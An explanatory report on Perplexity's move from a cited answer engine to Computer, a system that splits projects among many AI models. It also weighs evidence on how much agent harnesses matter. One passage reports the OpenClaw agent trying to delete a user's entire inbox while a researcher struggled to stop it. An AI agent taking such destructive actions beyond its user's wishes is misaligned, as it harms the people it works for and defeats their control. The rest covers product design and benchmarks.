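# Perplexity's shift from answer engine to model-agnostic agent orchestrator

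## Perplexity before and after February 2026

Perplexity AI is a privately held software company based in San Francisco. It became known for a service that answers users' questions by searching the web and citing its sources. On 25 February 2026 the company launched Computer, a product that carries out whole projects, such as planning a trip or building an app, by splitting them into parts and assigning each part to one of 19 models. Many of those models belong to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which also sell competing products.

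A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. With further training it can answer questions, summarise documents and write computer code. Training the most capable models takes so much money and computing power that only a handful of companies, known in the industry as frontier labs, do it. Perplexity is not a frontier lab. It mostly pays to use these labs' models through an API (application programming interface), a connection that lets its software send text to another company's model and get the output back. Perplexity has also built on open-weight models, including Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can download, run and modify the models.

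### How the answer engine works

Perplexity defines an answer engine in its help centre as a tool for "direct, detailed answers", in contrast to a traditional search engine, which returns a list of links for the user to read. An answer engine takes several steps to answer a question.

First, a language model interprets the question. "Jaguar top speed" may refer to the animal or the car, and an earlier question in the same conversation might make clear which. According to ByteByteGo's *How Perplexity Built an AI Google*, a walk-through for software engineers, Perplexity can use one of its own fine-tuned models for this step or another company's model, such as GPT-4.

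The interpreted query then goes to a search index, a constantly refreshed record of web pages. Perplexity's index covers hundreds of billions of pages, according to AiNews' *Perplexity Launches Search API for Developers with Internet-Scale Access*. The system splits each document into smaller units and ranks each unit separately against the query, so it returns passages rather than whole pages.

Perplexity works with passages because a language model will read them. A person can skim a long article for the relevant paragraph, but a model works from whatever text the software places in its context window, the limited amount it can take in at once. *What advanced AI models are included in a Perplexity Pro subscription?*, an early help page by Gomez, put that limit at around 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or very roughly 24,000 English words, for every model then on offer. A few long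 reports would fill it. One Perplexity executive told reporters at a briefing covered by the technology news site VentureBeat that the company had optimised its index for an AI that consumes snippets, "not for a human to see 10 blue links".

Finally, a model receives the question and the best passages, then writes a reply that cites the passages it used. Engineers call the whole method retrieval-augmented generation. It lets a model answer questions about events after its training, and it lets readers check the reply against its sources.

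The check is partial. Perplexity advises users to look at the sources for added confidence, since a model can misread a passage or combine two of them wrongly. Executives also explained at the same briefing that a citation to *The New York Times* does not necessarily mean that Perplexity's software read the article there. It may have found a summary elsewhere and cited the original, which sends any clicks to the newspaper. That may be fairer to the publisher, but the citation is then only as reliable as a summary the reader never sees. Several publishers, including the *Times*, have sued Perplexity over its use of their work.

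### What Perplexity owned and what it bought

Vespa's *Perplexity at a Glance*, a customer profile from a supplier of search software, puts the weight on what happens before the model runs: good passages separate a trustworthy answer from one that merely sounds plausible, and for Perplexity that "meant owning retrieval instead of renting it". Vespa has an obvious interest in saying so. Still, the division of labour it describes matches what Perplexity's executives told reporters. The company owned the index, the ranking system that picks the passages, and the website and apps through which people use them. In its earlier years it had relied on search results from Google and Microsoft's Bing, and by February 2026 it said that it no longer did. (Ownership here means control of the system. Vespa's software remains part of the infrastructure.)

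Perplexity usually used other companies' models to write its answers. The main exceptions were Sonar, an in-house model adapted from Llama, and a default model that Perplexity had tuned for speed and web browsing.

In the autumn of 2025 Perplexity also began selling outside developers access to its index through a search API. Its executives said in February that four of the seven largest American technology companies were already using the API in their products. They did not name the four, which may include some of the same firms Perplexity was paying for models, since those were also among the biggest in the industry.

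Because Perplexity owns its search system, it can also record which passages the system supplied for a query and which of them the model used in its answer. Executives argued that this improves later searches on similar subjects, and that a company selling only a search API cannot copy the method because it has no consumer product generating questions and answers. VentureBeat reported the argument without figures on how much ranking improves, so the size of the advantage is unknown. Perplexity keeps the record of useful passages when it replaces one model with another.

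The industry calls a product model-agnostic when the company can replace its models without rebuilding the rest. Perplexity's answer engine was model-agnostic years before Computer.

### From answering to acting

Aravind Srinivas, Denis Yarats, Johnny Ho and Andy Konwinski founded Perplexity in August 2022. Srinivas, the chief executive, had worked as an AI researcher at OpenAI and Google, according to Fortune (2024). The company released its search engine on 7 December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Early versions of ChatGPT could not search the web and gave no sources, which left an opening for a product that did both. Two million people visited Perplexity in February 2023. By September 2025 investors valued the company at $20 billion.

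Paying subscribers could choose which model wrote their answers. At first the options were the default model and models from OpenAI and Anthropic. By 2025 Perplexity offered Sonar, OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude 4.0 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a separate list of slower models for analytical questions. Srinivas later said that more than half of the company's business users selected several models within a single working day. The figure is hard to interpret without the number of users, but it suggests that many customers made real use of the choice.

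Up to this point, Perplexity's products answered questions. The company then moved to agents, which are language models run in a loop with tools. The model picks an action, such as opening a web page or filling in a form, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result. The model then picks the next action, and the loop repeats until the task is finished or the agent gets stuck. In January 2025, Perplexity released an early phone assistant that could find a song or use a ride-hailing app. Its larger attempt at an agent was Comet, a web browser.

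Comet came out on 9 July 2025, at first only for subscribers to Perplexity Max, the $200-a-month plan. Perplexity built it on Chromium, the open-source base of Google's Chrome, so it ran Chrome extensions and users could import their bookmarks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity introduces Comet browser with AI-powered automation tools* (2025). Perplexity's own search was the default. A sidebar assistant could summarise the page on screen and carry out tasks. Engadget's *Perplexity's Comet AI browser is available now for $200 per month* (2025) gave sending an email and buying a product as examples. Over the summer the company added a separate assistant to every new tab. Max subscribers also got an email assistant, which could arrange a meeting or draft a reply when copied into a thread, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity releases Comet browser globally at no cost after three-month limited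 rollout*.

In October Perplexity made Comet free on Mac and Windows, and in November it released an Android version, which Bloomberg's *Perplexity Debuts AI Browser on Mobile, Extending Google Rivalry* (2025) presented as a further challenge to Google. Executives claimed in February 2026 that people used Comet's agent three to five times as much as ChatGPT's. They were comparing an internal count with a news outlet's published figures for a rival, and the two may not measure the same thing.

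A browser agent's mistakes can be harder to undo than an answer engine's. If the answer engine misreads a source, the user can catch the error by checking the link, but an assistant that misreads an instruction may have already sent an email by the time the user notices.

### The end of advertising

While it was building Comet, Perplexity was giving up on advertising, which pays for most web search. It had been among the first companies to try advertising in a generative AI product when it began showing sponsored responses in 2024. It stopped accepting new advertisers in October 2025 and started removing existing advertisements late that year. The change became widely known in February 2026, a week before Computer launched, when an executive told the *Financial Times* that Perplexity was in the "accuracy business". The Decoder quoted the remark in its headline, *Perplexity pulls advertising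 from its search engine, calling itself an "accuracy business"*.

The company's stated reason was that users who see an advertisement beside an answer begin to doubt the answer. This has some support from an Ipsos poll, cited by the market research firm EMARKETER, in which 63% of US adults said that advertisements in AI search results made them trust the results less. But EMARKETER also linked the October decision to Perplexity's struggle to make money from AI search. A year earlier, Srinivas had said on a podcast that advertising could become the main source of income "if we crack it", according to The Deep View's *Perplexity shuns ads for enterprises, devices*. Advertising also favors companies with large audiences. Perplexity claimed more than 100 million users, and *Wired* put the number nearer 60 million, while ChatGPT had 800 million a week. Failure to make advertising work would explain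 these events at least as well as a change of mind about trust.

Perplexity now depended mainly on subscriptions, priced from $20 to $200 a month. Somebody paying $200 will probably expect more than better search results, and a product that completes whole tasks is easier to sell at that price than one that answers questions.

### The launch of Computer

Srinivas had been one of the most visible AI executives on social media, but in early 2026 he nearly stopped posting. Goldman (2026), in *After months of quiet, Perplexity’s CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment*, reported that some observers had begun to wonder whether the company had lost its way. His silence stood out because everyone else was talking about agents. These included two products from Perplexity's own suppliers, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write, run and correct software.

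The third, OpenClaw, was an open-source agent made by a single Austrian programmer, Peter Steinberger, whom OpenAI then hired. It spread very quickly in February 2026. It appealed to people because it could work across their files, email and messaging apps, and they often ran it on a dedicated Mac mini. This broad access also made it dangerous. In the week of Computer's launch, Summer Yue, an AI security researcher at Meta, posted screenshots of frantic attempts to stop OpenClaw from deleting an entire inbox. OpenClaw also took some skill to set up, and Srinivas told Goldman that Perplexity's own engineers had needed a long time to do it.

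Perplexity also faced pressure from Google. Its answer engine had set it apart while Google returned links, but Google was now adding written answers to its own search through a feature named AI Mode. Perplexity's executives took this as a compliment, telling reporters that "Google is changing to be like Perplexity". A redesign that Google announced in the spring of 2026 supported their claim. It was built around AI answers, and Google described it as the biggest change to its search bar in more than 25 years (Olson, 2026, *Google's AI Shift Is Causing a Collective Freak-Out*). Because Google can offer cited answers for free to nearly everyone who searches, a smaller rival needs something else to sell.

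On 25 February, Srinivas wrote on X that the company had spent two months "silently" working on "the next big thing". Perplexity presented Computer as offering what OpenClaw did without the need for terminal commands or a spare machine. It ran in the cloud, isolated from the user's own devices, and users could start a job from a phone or from the workplace chat service Slack. At first only Max subscribers had access.

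Subscribers to the answer engine had picked one model from a menu and received one answer. Computer assigned a model to each part of the job, although users could still make the assignments by hand. Srinivas argued for building the company around this approach, on the grounds that the coordinating system is the product and each model only a tool. Access to several models, previously a convenience, thus became central to the company's strategy.

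Perplexity followed Computer with these launches in 2026:

- 11 March: Personal Computer and an enterprise version of Computer, according to The Next Web's *Perplexity turns your Mac mini into a 24/7 AI agent* (2026)
- 25 August: Portable Computer, according to SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity AI launches Portable Computer on-device AI agent* (2026)
- 1 September: hybrid compute, according to Engadget's *Perplexity's Hybrid Compute splits sensitive tasks between cloud and local AI*

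## How Computer plans a task and assigns it to models

A user of Computer describes a result, such as a finished report, and a language model works out the steps. The model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and working loop. The model and harness form the orchestrator, which plans the task, assigns the parts and assembles the results. For each part, it can start a subagent, a separate agent with its own instructions and context window. Routing means choosing which model receives a given request or subtask.

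Perplexity has described this process mainly in outline. Most of the finer detail comes from *Perplexity Computer*, a mostly plausible third-party teardown that labels its claims as confirmed or inferred. The labels need some care because many of the "confirmed" claims rest on work by another outsider, Ajit Singh, who examined Computer's system prompt (the standing instructions its model receives) and observed which tools it called. The teardown also lists Nano Banana, Google's image generator, as an internal model.

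### One request from start to finish

Suppose the owner of a small payroll-software firm asks Computer for a report on five competitors, with a spreadsheet of their prices and a web page summarising the findings. *Perplexity launches ‘Computer’ super agent* (Jones, 2026) reported at launch that Computer could create a website, write a report or generate a dataset, so this is an ordinary request. According to the *Perplexity Computer* teardown, reviewers have also had it run ten competitor-research subagents at once and combine their findings.

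The orchestrator receives the request and anything the harness adds, which can include stored facts about the user and one or more "skills". These are text files with instructions for a particular kind of work, such as making slides or checking sources over several rounds of research. Computer has more than 50 built in, and users can upload their own. Perplexity documents the skills, but we can only guess how the software picks the relevant ones. It probably compares the meaning of the request with each skill rather than just matching keywords.

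Computer then breaks the goal into tasks and subtasks. This step is documented, and the user sees the result as a checklist. Since May 2026, Computer has also drafted a plan and waited for approval before starting an expensive task (Zieminski, 2026, *Perplexity Computer in May 2026*).

Computer's rules for dividing a task are not public. In other systems, developers write such rules in plain English. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation among agents, includes instructions for an orchestrator with several kinds of subagent. Under these rules, the orchestrator assigns three independent monthly summaries to three agents in parallel, reuses one set of instructions for five web pages that need the same check, and sends a job that spans several systems to a planning agent first. Computer's rules may well be similar. If so, it would research the five competitors in parallel, since no competitor's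 prices depend on another's. The spreadsheet has to come after that research, and the web page has to come after the spreadsheet.

To start a subagent, the orchestrator calls a tool named `run_subagent` with a task and the background it needs, and the subagent receives nothing else from the conversation. These details come from Singh's work, but the arrangement is common. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes subagents that work in isolated contexts, each for a limited number of rounds. Only the main agent can edit the to-do list, which prevents two subagents from changing it at once. Early versions of that system gave subagents all of the main agent's tools, but the later design gives each only some of them.

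The researchers don't have access to each other's work, so the orchestrator's instructions are very important. If the instructions don't specify monthly prices per employee, one researcher may return annual prices and another a discount for new customers.

Each subagent also needs a model, and in the *Perplexity Computer* teardown the choice depends largely on the type of subagent. Research subagents ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, while those building websites ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the payroll example, Google's model would collect the prices and Anthropic's would build the page. The research subagents would presumably use tools for searching and reading pages, and the builder would use tools for writing files and running commands. The teardown attributes the choice of model both to the orchestrator and to a separate "meta-router" that decides in milliseconds. These may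 be two stages of one process, but it is unclear which makes the final choice.

Techzine reported that the subagents work asynchronously, so one can draft a document while another collects the data for it. Researching five competitors at once should therefore take about as long as researching the one that takes longest.

Suppose that one competitor publishes no prices. Perplexity says that when Computer runs into a problem, it creates new subagents to solve it. They can look for supplementary information, write code or find an API key. In this case, a new subagent might search customer reviews for the missing price.

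The available accounts do not settle which component starts that subagent. Singh found only two levels, an orchestrator and its subagents, so a research subagent that gets stuck would have to report back and let the orchestrator start another. But Techzine listed "creating subagents" among Gemini's jobs at launch, which suggests that a research model could start subagents of its own.

When the subagents finish, they save their results as files in a shared workspace, and the orchestrator reads them. The *Perplexity Computer* teardown infers that, as a result, a long price table does not have to fit into a message between models, and anyone tracing an error can open the files later. How the orchestrator merges the results must also be inferred. In *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, the main agent is instructed to organise its response by topic rather than summarise each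 subagent in turn. A comparison of competitors would need to be organised the same way. A good orchestrator should also notice at this stage that the prices are in different units, but the design does not guarantee this.

Computer is supposed to interrupt the user only when it needs input. It has one tool for asking a question and waiting for the answer, and another for requesting approval before a risky action, such as sending an email, making a purchase or deleting a file. If the owner had also asked Computer to email the report to the sales team, it would have to stop for approval before sending it.

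### The models at launch and in late 2026

Perplexity named the following jobs for the best-known of the 19 launch models, according to VentureBeat:

| Job | Model | Maker |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and code | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic |
| Deep research | Gemini | Google |
| Recall from very long texts, wide web search | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI |
| Quick, light tasks | Grok | xAI |
| Images | Nano Banana | Google |
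| Video | Veo 3.1 | Google |

Fortune (2026) also reported that Opus 4.6 handled orchestration and coding. The *Perplexity Computer* teardown lists some of the other models, including smaller Claude and Gemini models, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex for specialised programming, a speech model from ElevenLabs and Perplexity's own Sonar. Nine of the 12 entries in its list come from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, so Computer was more dependent on a few suppliers than one would expect from the number of models.

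Perplexity said from the start that the roster of models would change, and the most important role, the default orchestrator, changed quickly. Claude Opus 4.7 replaced Opus 4.6, and on 4 May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 replaced Opus 4.7. Zieminski (2026), in *Perplexity Computer, Going Into 2027*, counted "three orchestrators in 68 days". Users could still select Opus, and by the summer they could also choose Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model.

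The May update also made OpenAI's GPT Image 2 the default for making and editing images, tasks Perplexity had assigned to Nano Banana in February. In September Perplexity added a setting for how much effort Computer puts into a task, with Light, Standard, High and Ultra levels and a Custom option. Perplexity has also post-trained its own orchestrator, and some work can now run on models on the user's Mac.

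The full roster is harder to establish for late 2026 than for launch. GPT-5.5 is the last default orchestrator with a firm starting date, but it may have been replaced by December. In September, OpenAI's *Perplexity trusts GPT-6 Astra with end-to-end systems* described how Perplexity, as a customer, used Astra, a much newer model, to write communications, edit software and monitor its production systems. OpenAI did not name Astra as Computer's orchestrator.

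### Workspace, browser, connectors and memory

Computer carries out the models' requests for each task in a separate, isolated cloud workspace. The workspace has a file system and can run programs in Python and other languages. For the payroll report, a subagent could write and run a short program that turns the collected prices into a spreadsheet. If the program failed, the subagent could read the error message and correct the program.

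Files stay in the workspace between steps, so a later subagent can use an earlier one's work. NeuronFeed, a technology news site, reported that Computer ran thousands of these sessions per minute. Accounts differ on how Perplexity isolated sessions from one another in the early workspace. NeuronFeed described Kubernetes pods, groups of programs managed together on shared servers, while the *Perplexity Computer* teardown described Firecracker microVMs, small virtual machines that start in under 125 milliseconds. The two can be combined, so both accounts may be right. Since 15 July 2026, all sessions have run in SPACE, a Perplexity system built on Firecracker, according to Zieminski.

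The browser runs separately from the workspace. It uses technology from Comet and lets an agent click through pages whose content a simple download would not fully capture. A competitor's price calculator, for example, may show a figure only after someone enters the number of employees.

Connectors give Computer access to other services, including Gmail, Slack, GitHub and Salesforce. The *Perplexity Computer* teardown puts their number at more than 400. The connector for Snowflake, a data warehouse, turns plain-language questions into database queries, so the payroll firm could compare its competitors' prices with its own sales records.

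Computer keeps information in three places, which are easy to confuse because all of them serve as a kind of memory:

- The orchestrator's context window holds the current conversation. When it fills up, the software replaces earlier exchanges with a summary.
- The workspace holds the task's files, including any that are too long for the context window.
- Long-term memory holds preferences and facts about the user, and carries them from one conversation to the next.

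Summaries lose detail, so important facts are safer in a file. Even so, one reviewer in the teardown spent two days on a coding project, and Computer kept track of the work through dozens of failed builds and several rounds of summarising.

Perplexity advertises tasks that run "for hours or even months". The longer figure makes more sense given that Computer has a scheduling tool. The payroll firm could ask Computer to check competitors' prices every Monday and update the spreadsheet. That task might last for months, but the models would work for only a few minutes each week.

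### Search as code

Perplexity has also changed how Computer searches the web. An agent normally writes a query, reads the results and writes another, often many times. Each round adds text, much of it irrelevant, to the context window, and the agent can change only the search terms.

The Decoder's *Perplexity's "Search as Code" lets AI models write their own search pipelines* describes the alternative, in which the model writes a Python program that carries out the whole search in an isolated workspace. Perplexity has split its search engine into separate functions that the program can call, such as those for retrieving, filtering, deduplicating and ranking pages. The model can then run many queries at once and read only the results that pass its filters. It can still use the standard search for simple questions.

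Perplexity tested the method on 200 critical software vulnerabilities published between 2023 and 2025. For each one, an agent had to find the vendor's official advisory, the affected software and the exact version that fixed the problem. The model wrote a program that first ran parallel searches suited to each vendor's security bulletin format, then searched again to fill gaps in the results, and finally checked that the vulnerability, product and version matched. The agent used 85% fewer tokens than Perplexity's standard method. Competing systems got less than a quarter of the data right.

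The vulnerability task suits the method especially well because it involves many similar lookups whose answers a program can check. Gains over Perplexity's older method ranged from 7% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, to 45% on WANDR, Perplexity's own test of broad research. Compiling a table of competitors' prices is more like the vulnerability task than like finding a single obscure fact, so it should benefit more than most requests.

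Search as code also ties Perplexity's search more closely to the models it buys. Johnny Ho, a co-founder, said in OpenAI's customer story that the search engine improves whenever the model gets better at writing code. Perplexity owns the index and the search functions, but an orchestrator model that is worse at writing code should make worse use of them.

### Four ways to use several models

Many products offer multiple models, but in quite different ways. The simplest is to let the user pick one from a menu, as Perplexity's answer engine does. This works well only if the user knows which model suits the question.

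Automatic routing chooses the model for the user. The model menu for GitHub's Copilot coding agent includes an Auto option, which chooses partly by availability and to reduce rate limiting (caps on how many requests a user may send). An automatic choice can therefore help the seller manage its capacity as well as meet the user's needs. Model suppliers also route requests themselves. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model's safeguards automatically send many flagged questions about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models, so a company that pays for Fable 5.2 may get an answer from one of those instead.

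Orchestration involves a series of decisions, each of which depends on what has happened so far. A router's job ends once it has sent the payroll owner's request to a good research model. An orchestrator has to detect that a price is missing, decide whether to keep looking, and delay the web page until the spreadsheet is ready. Perplexity's staff do not always distinguish the two terms. Denis Yarats, the company's chief technology officer, explained orchestration on a podcast by asking "how would you route this query to an appropriate system?"

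Model Council, another Perplexity feature, sends the same question to three models at once instead of dividing the work among them. A fourth model compares their answers and merges them into one. The user can read the answers side by side and see where they differ. This description comes from *Model Council* (Barry, 2026), a mailing-list post that Perplexity's own AI wrote, citing the company's help centre. In May 2026 the feature was available only on the Max plan.

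Model Council is most useful when the answers differ, because the user then knows what to check. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since three models that read the same web page may all repeat its mistake. For the payroll report, the owner might use Model Council to ask which competitor poses the greatest threat, but using it to collect prices would be wasteful.

### Could Computer lose its planner?

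Perplexity describes Computer as model-agnostic, which is easy to believe for the more specialised jobs. If xAI had withdrawn Grok in February, another fast model could have taken over the light tasks. The claim is harder to believe for the planner, because every task went through Claude Opus 4.6.

If Anthropic had withdrawn Opus 4.6 without warning, new tasks would have stalled until Perplexity replaced it. A supplier's API may not provide a substitute. When Anthropic retired two older Claude models on 15 June 2026, requests to them began returning errors "with no automatic fallback", according to Claude Marketplaces (2026), an unofficial digest for Claude users. Perplexity would have needed its own software to detect the failure and switch models.

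Most of the rest of Computer would have remained, because the search index, workspaces, connectors, stored memories and skills did not belong to Anthropic. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were already part of Computer and could have read the same files and instructions. Perplexity could probably have restored some service quickly, although it has not published a test of this.

Restoring the same quality would have been more difficult. Perplexity had presumably adjusted its instructions and tools to suit Opus, and a model's results depend heavily on the harness around it. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the model scored 99.9% on a reasoning benchmark in a harness made by its developer, OpenAI, and 62.7% in a neutral one. Perplexity would have been changing the model rather than the harness, but the gap shows how much can depend on the fit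 between the two.

The planner also affects how well other models do their work. Every, a technology publication, tested models on rewriting badly written software. GPT-5.5 scored 62.5 on its best run, about twice Opus 4.7's score, but it did best when carrying out a plan that Opus 4.7 had written. This is only one benchmark, but it suggests that a model chosen to replace the planner may be weaker at planning even if it is excellent at the work itself.

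Losing all of Anthropic's models would have done more damage. In the *Perplexity Computer* teardown, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also ran the general-purpose and website-building subagents and one of the two kinds of coding subagent. The payroll report would have lost the models used for planning and web development. Gemini could still have done research, but nothing would have coordinated it.

The switch to GPT-5.5 in May tested parts of this scenario. It showed that Perplexity could move the default planning role from one supplier to another while keeping the product running. But Perplexity chose when to make that change, and it had drawbacks for users. One reader of Zieminski's review warned that a prompt built around the quirks of Opus 4.7 "quietly stops working" when the default changes, and advised people to lock in the model as well as the workflow. This protects them from a new default, but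 they would still have to switch if their chosen model became unavailable.

That loss came in June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5, three days after the model's release on 9 June. Anthropic disabled the model for all customers to ensure compliance. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the shutdown as abrupt and said that Anthropic's other models, apart from the related Mythos 5, would not be affected. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to a notice reproduced by Willison (2026). The same day, Perplexity (2026) announced on X that Fable 5 was "once again available in Computer as an orchestrator model".

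Computer had therefore lost one of its planners for nearly three weeks because of a decision that neither Perplexity nor Anthropic had made. By June, GPT-5.5 was the default and Opus was still available, so the loss mainly affected users who had chosen the missing planner. In February, when Computer had only one planner, suddenly losing it could have stopped every new task.

Perplexity's announcement did not explain what happened to the tasks Fable 5 was running when access ended. Their files could have remained in the workspace, but a new planner would also have needed a record of what Fable 5 had already tried and the rest of its plan. *Your files stay put* (Nuñez, 2026) reports that Perplexity has since introduced a system, in September, that can pass parts of a running task from a cloud model to one on the user's Mac without restarting the task or losing its context. That handover is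 planned and both models are available, which makes it easier than recovering after one suddenly disappears.

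## The argument that products, not models, hold AI back

Perplexity can afford to replace its planners if the system around them matters more than any one of them. Srinivas argues that it does. "The orchestration is the product," he told Goldman when Computer launched. "The model is a tool." His interviews and posts, together with Perplexity's launch text, amount to an argument with four premises:

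1. Models can do more than the products around them bring out.
2. Different models are best at different kinds of work.
3. Users cannot match models to tasks, or connect them to the necessary tools, by themselves.
4. A company tied to no single family of models is best placed to do this for them.

The conclusion is that the product is the coordinating system, whichever models it uses. Premise 4 depends heavily on premise 2, because neutrality between model makers is worth much less if one maker's models are best at everything.

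### What Srinivas said and what others wrote

Srinivas has argued for specialisation. He told Goldman that a good team has "diverse strengths", and he wrote on X that "when models specialise, they just become tools similar to the file system". On ease of use, he said, "Even your mom can text on the app and delegate tasks." In June 2026 he appeared on the technology podcast 20VC, whose episode page, *Aravind Srinivas* (2026), lists "The Model Is NOT The Product" among the topics. That wording is the podcast's, but it is close to what he had told Goldman.

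The claim that products hold models back comes from Perplexity's launch text and circulated mainly in paraphrase. The Neural Edge's newsletter item *Perplexity launches “Personal Computer”* paraphrased it as saying that products designed around the most advanced models "hinder their full potential".

The news report *Aravind Srinivas unveils ‘Perplexity Computer’, an AI system that runs projects end-to-end* (Padmanabhan, 2026) attributes a stronger claim to Srinivas, that models were becoming more capable but harder to deploy effectively on their own. This is the reporter's summary, and none of the posts quoted in the article makes that point. The closest statement is a line from Perplexity's blog, where the company argues that a harness able to coordinate many models becomes "the most powerful one" as the models improve.

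If models were getting harder to use on their own, each new release would increase the need for a product like Computer, but if they are merely underused, a better model might reduce that need.

### How much the harness changes a model's results

Researchers can test the first premise by keeping the model fixed and changing the harness, which sometimes makes a large difference. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code. On SWE-bench Verified, a related test based on real bug reports, the choice of harness changed the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11 percentage points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. By comparison, papers often present a gain of 2 to 4 points as a meaningful advance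 in a model.

An engineer at Anthropic asked Opus 4.5 to build a program for making retro video games. The model alone produced a program that looked right, but the game characters did not respond to the controls. The engineer then gave the same one-sentence request to a harness with three agents. One expanded the request into a 16-feature specification, another wrote the code, and the third clicked through the running program and reported bugs. This time the game worked, at more than 20 times the cost. This was a single comparison, judged by the harness's designer, but it involved the kind of long, open-ended project that Perplexity sells Computer for.

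*OfficePrism* (2026) covers office tasks, which are closer to Computer's market than bug fixing is. It compares ten models in five harnesses and tests each model under two sets of conditions. The median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 8.6 points, and the gaps ranged from 3.5 to 15.4.

It is easy to read too much into such gaps, because an agent's score varies between runs of the same setup. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten runs of one unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. So even if five harnesses are equally good, the best score will beat the worst.

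Liu and Han tested seven models in three harnesses, with repeated runs as a control: Claude Code, a full commercial product; OpenCode, an open-source rival; and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model only a command line and does not manage its context window. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, but so did running the same harness again. They gave most of the remaining tasks to four of the models, whose scores in Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points.

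They found exceptions. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, a gap linked to its failure to continue responses that hit the output limit. But with a DeepSeek model, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, report larger effects on more difficult work. They paired five models with four configurable harnesses, and also tested Claude and GPT in their makers' own harnesses. The following scores are for 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4:

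| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 49.2% | not tested |
| Codex (OpenAI) | not tested | 55.6% |

Claude solved nearly twice as many tasks in OpenHands as in PI, while GPT did best in PI. With so few tasks, a difference of a few points could easily be chance, but a 27-point drop is hard to attribute to chance.

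The causes were often mundane. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so 34 runs across two of the benchmarks got stuck waiting for a command that never finished. GPT usually set its own time limits and avoided the problem. OpenHands stops a run when the model keeps repeating a failed action. It stopped 55 runs for this reason, 48 of them because the model Kimi K3 kept trying to edit a file without supplying the new text.

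So the first premise is true of products that handle errors badly, cut off responses or let the context window overflow. Once a harness avoids those mistakes, further engineering seems to add much less, at least in coding. Liu and Han mention one study of 35 consecutive releases of a harness, which together nearly doubled token use without significantly improving the score. They also cite a benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, on which scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses using the same model and by 16.8 points across twelve models using the same harness. On that evidence, a customer would gain more from a better model than from a better harness.

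But these tests leave out much of what Computer adds. Liu and Han cut off their agents' internet access, and Li and colleagues added no memory, skills or external connections. A model cannot analyse a firm's Salesforce records if it cannot open them, however high its benchmark scores. That part of the premise hardly needs testing, but it supports the case for any product with good connectors, including one that uses a single model.

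### Whether better models need less around them

Developers have often built harnesses to compensate for weaknesses that the next model did not have. A developer writing for AWS, Amazon's cloud business, described this problem with Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. The team first used a traditional orchestration framework, in which programmers specify a workflow's steps in advance. Adapting to each change in the product or in users' behaviour then took significant work. Computer's planner chooses its own steps, which should reduce this problem, but Perplexity still writes instructions and skills to compensate for what current models do badly.

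Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, measured what individual parts of a harness contribute. They built one harness, switched parts of it on and off, and ran it with four open-weight models, including three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3. One part was a written plan that the model had to keep up to date. On SWE-bench Verified, the plan raised the smallest Nemotron's score from 13.6% to 25.2%. The largest Nemotron scored 2 points lower with the plan but cost about 30% less to run, mostly because it did less checking after its edits.

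Specialised tools for reading, searching and editing files showed a similar pattern. With only a command line, the smallest model scored 15 points lower, while the largest scored 3.6 points higher at less than half the cost because it could combine several operations in one command. Ability did not fully explain these differences, since a Mistral model that did about as well as the largest Nemotron with the full set of tools lost 23 points without them.

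Removing or summarising old material in the context window helped much more when the window was small. It raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by an average of 35.7 points with a window of 32,000 tokens, the limit that once applied to every model in Perplexity's answer engine, but by only 2.7 points with 128,000 tokens.

All four models are much weaker than the ones Computer uses for planning. Anthropic's engineer had a similar experience with stronger models. An earlier harness had repeatedly cleared the context window and started a fresh agent, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as the window filled. Opus 4.5 mostly did not do this, so the engineer removed the resets. After Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer also stopped dividing the work into short stages, and the new model wrote code coherently for more than two hours without them.

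Two parts of the harness remained, the planner and the evaluator. Without the planner, the model started building too soon and produced a program with fewer features. The evaluator still caught missing functions in a music production program, but it had become a waste of money on tasks that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone. The engineer concluded that the range of useful harness designs "doesn't shrink as models improve" but moves to harder tasks.

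*Harness-Bench* (2026) offers some support for that view. Across ten models, seven harnesses and 274 tasks, stronger models' results varied less between harnesses when the measure allowed some mistakes (a correlation of −0.73), but this relationship nearly disappeared when only full marks counted (+0.16). Ten models are too few for precise estimates. Still, a strong model may get most of a job right in any reasonable harness but need a good one to finish it, which matters to a customer who wants a report to send to a client.

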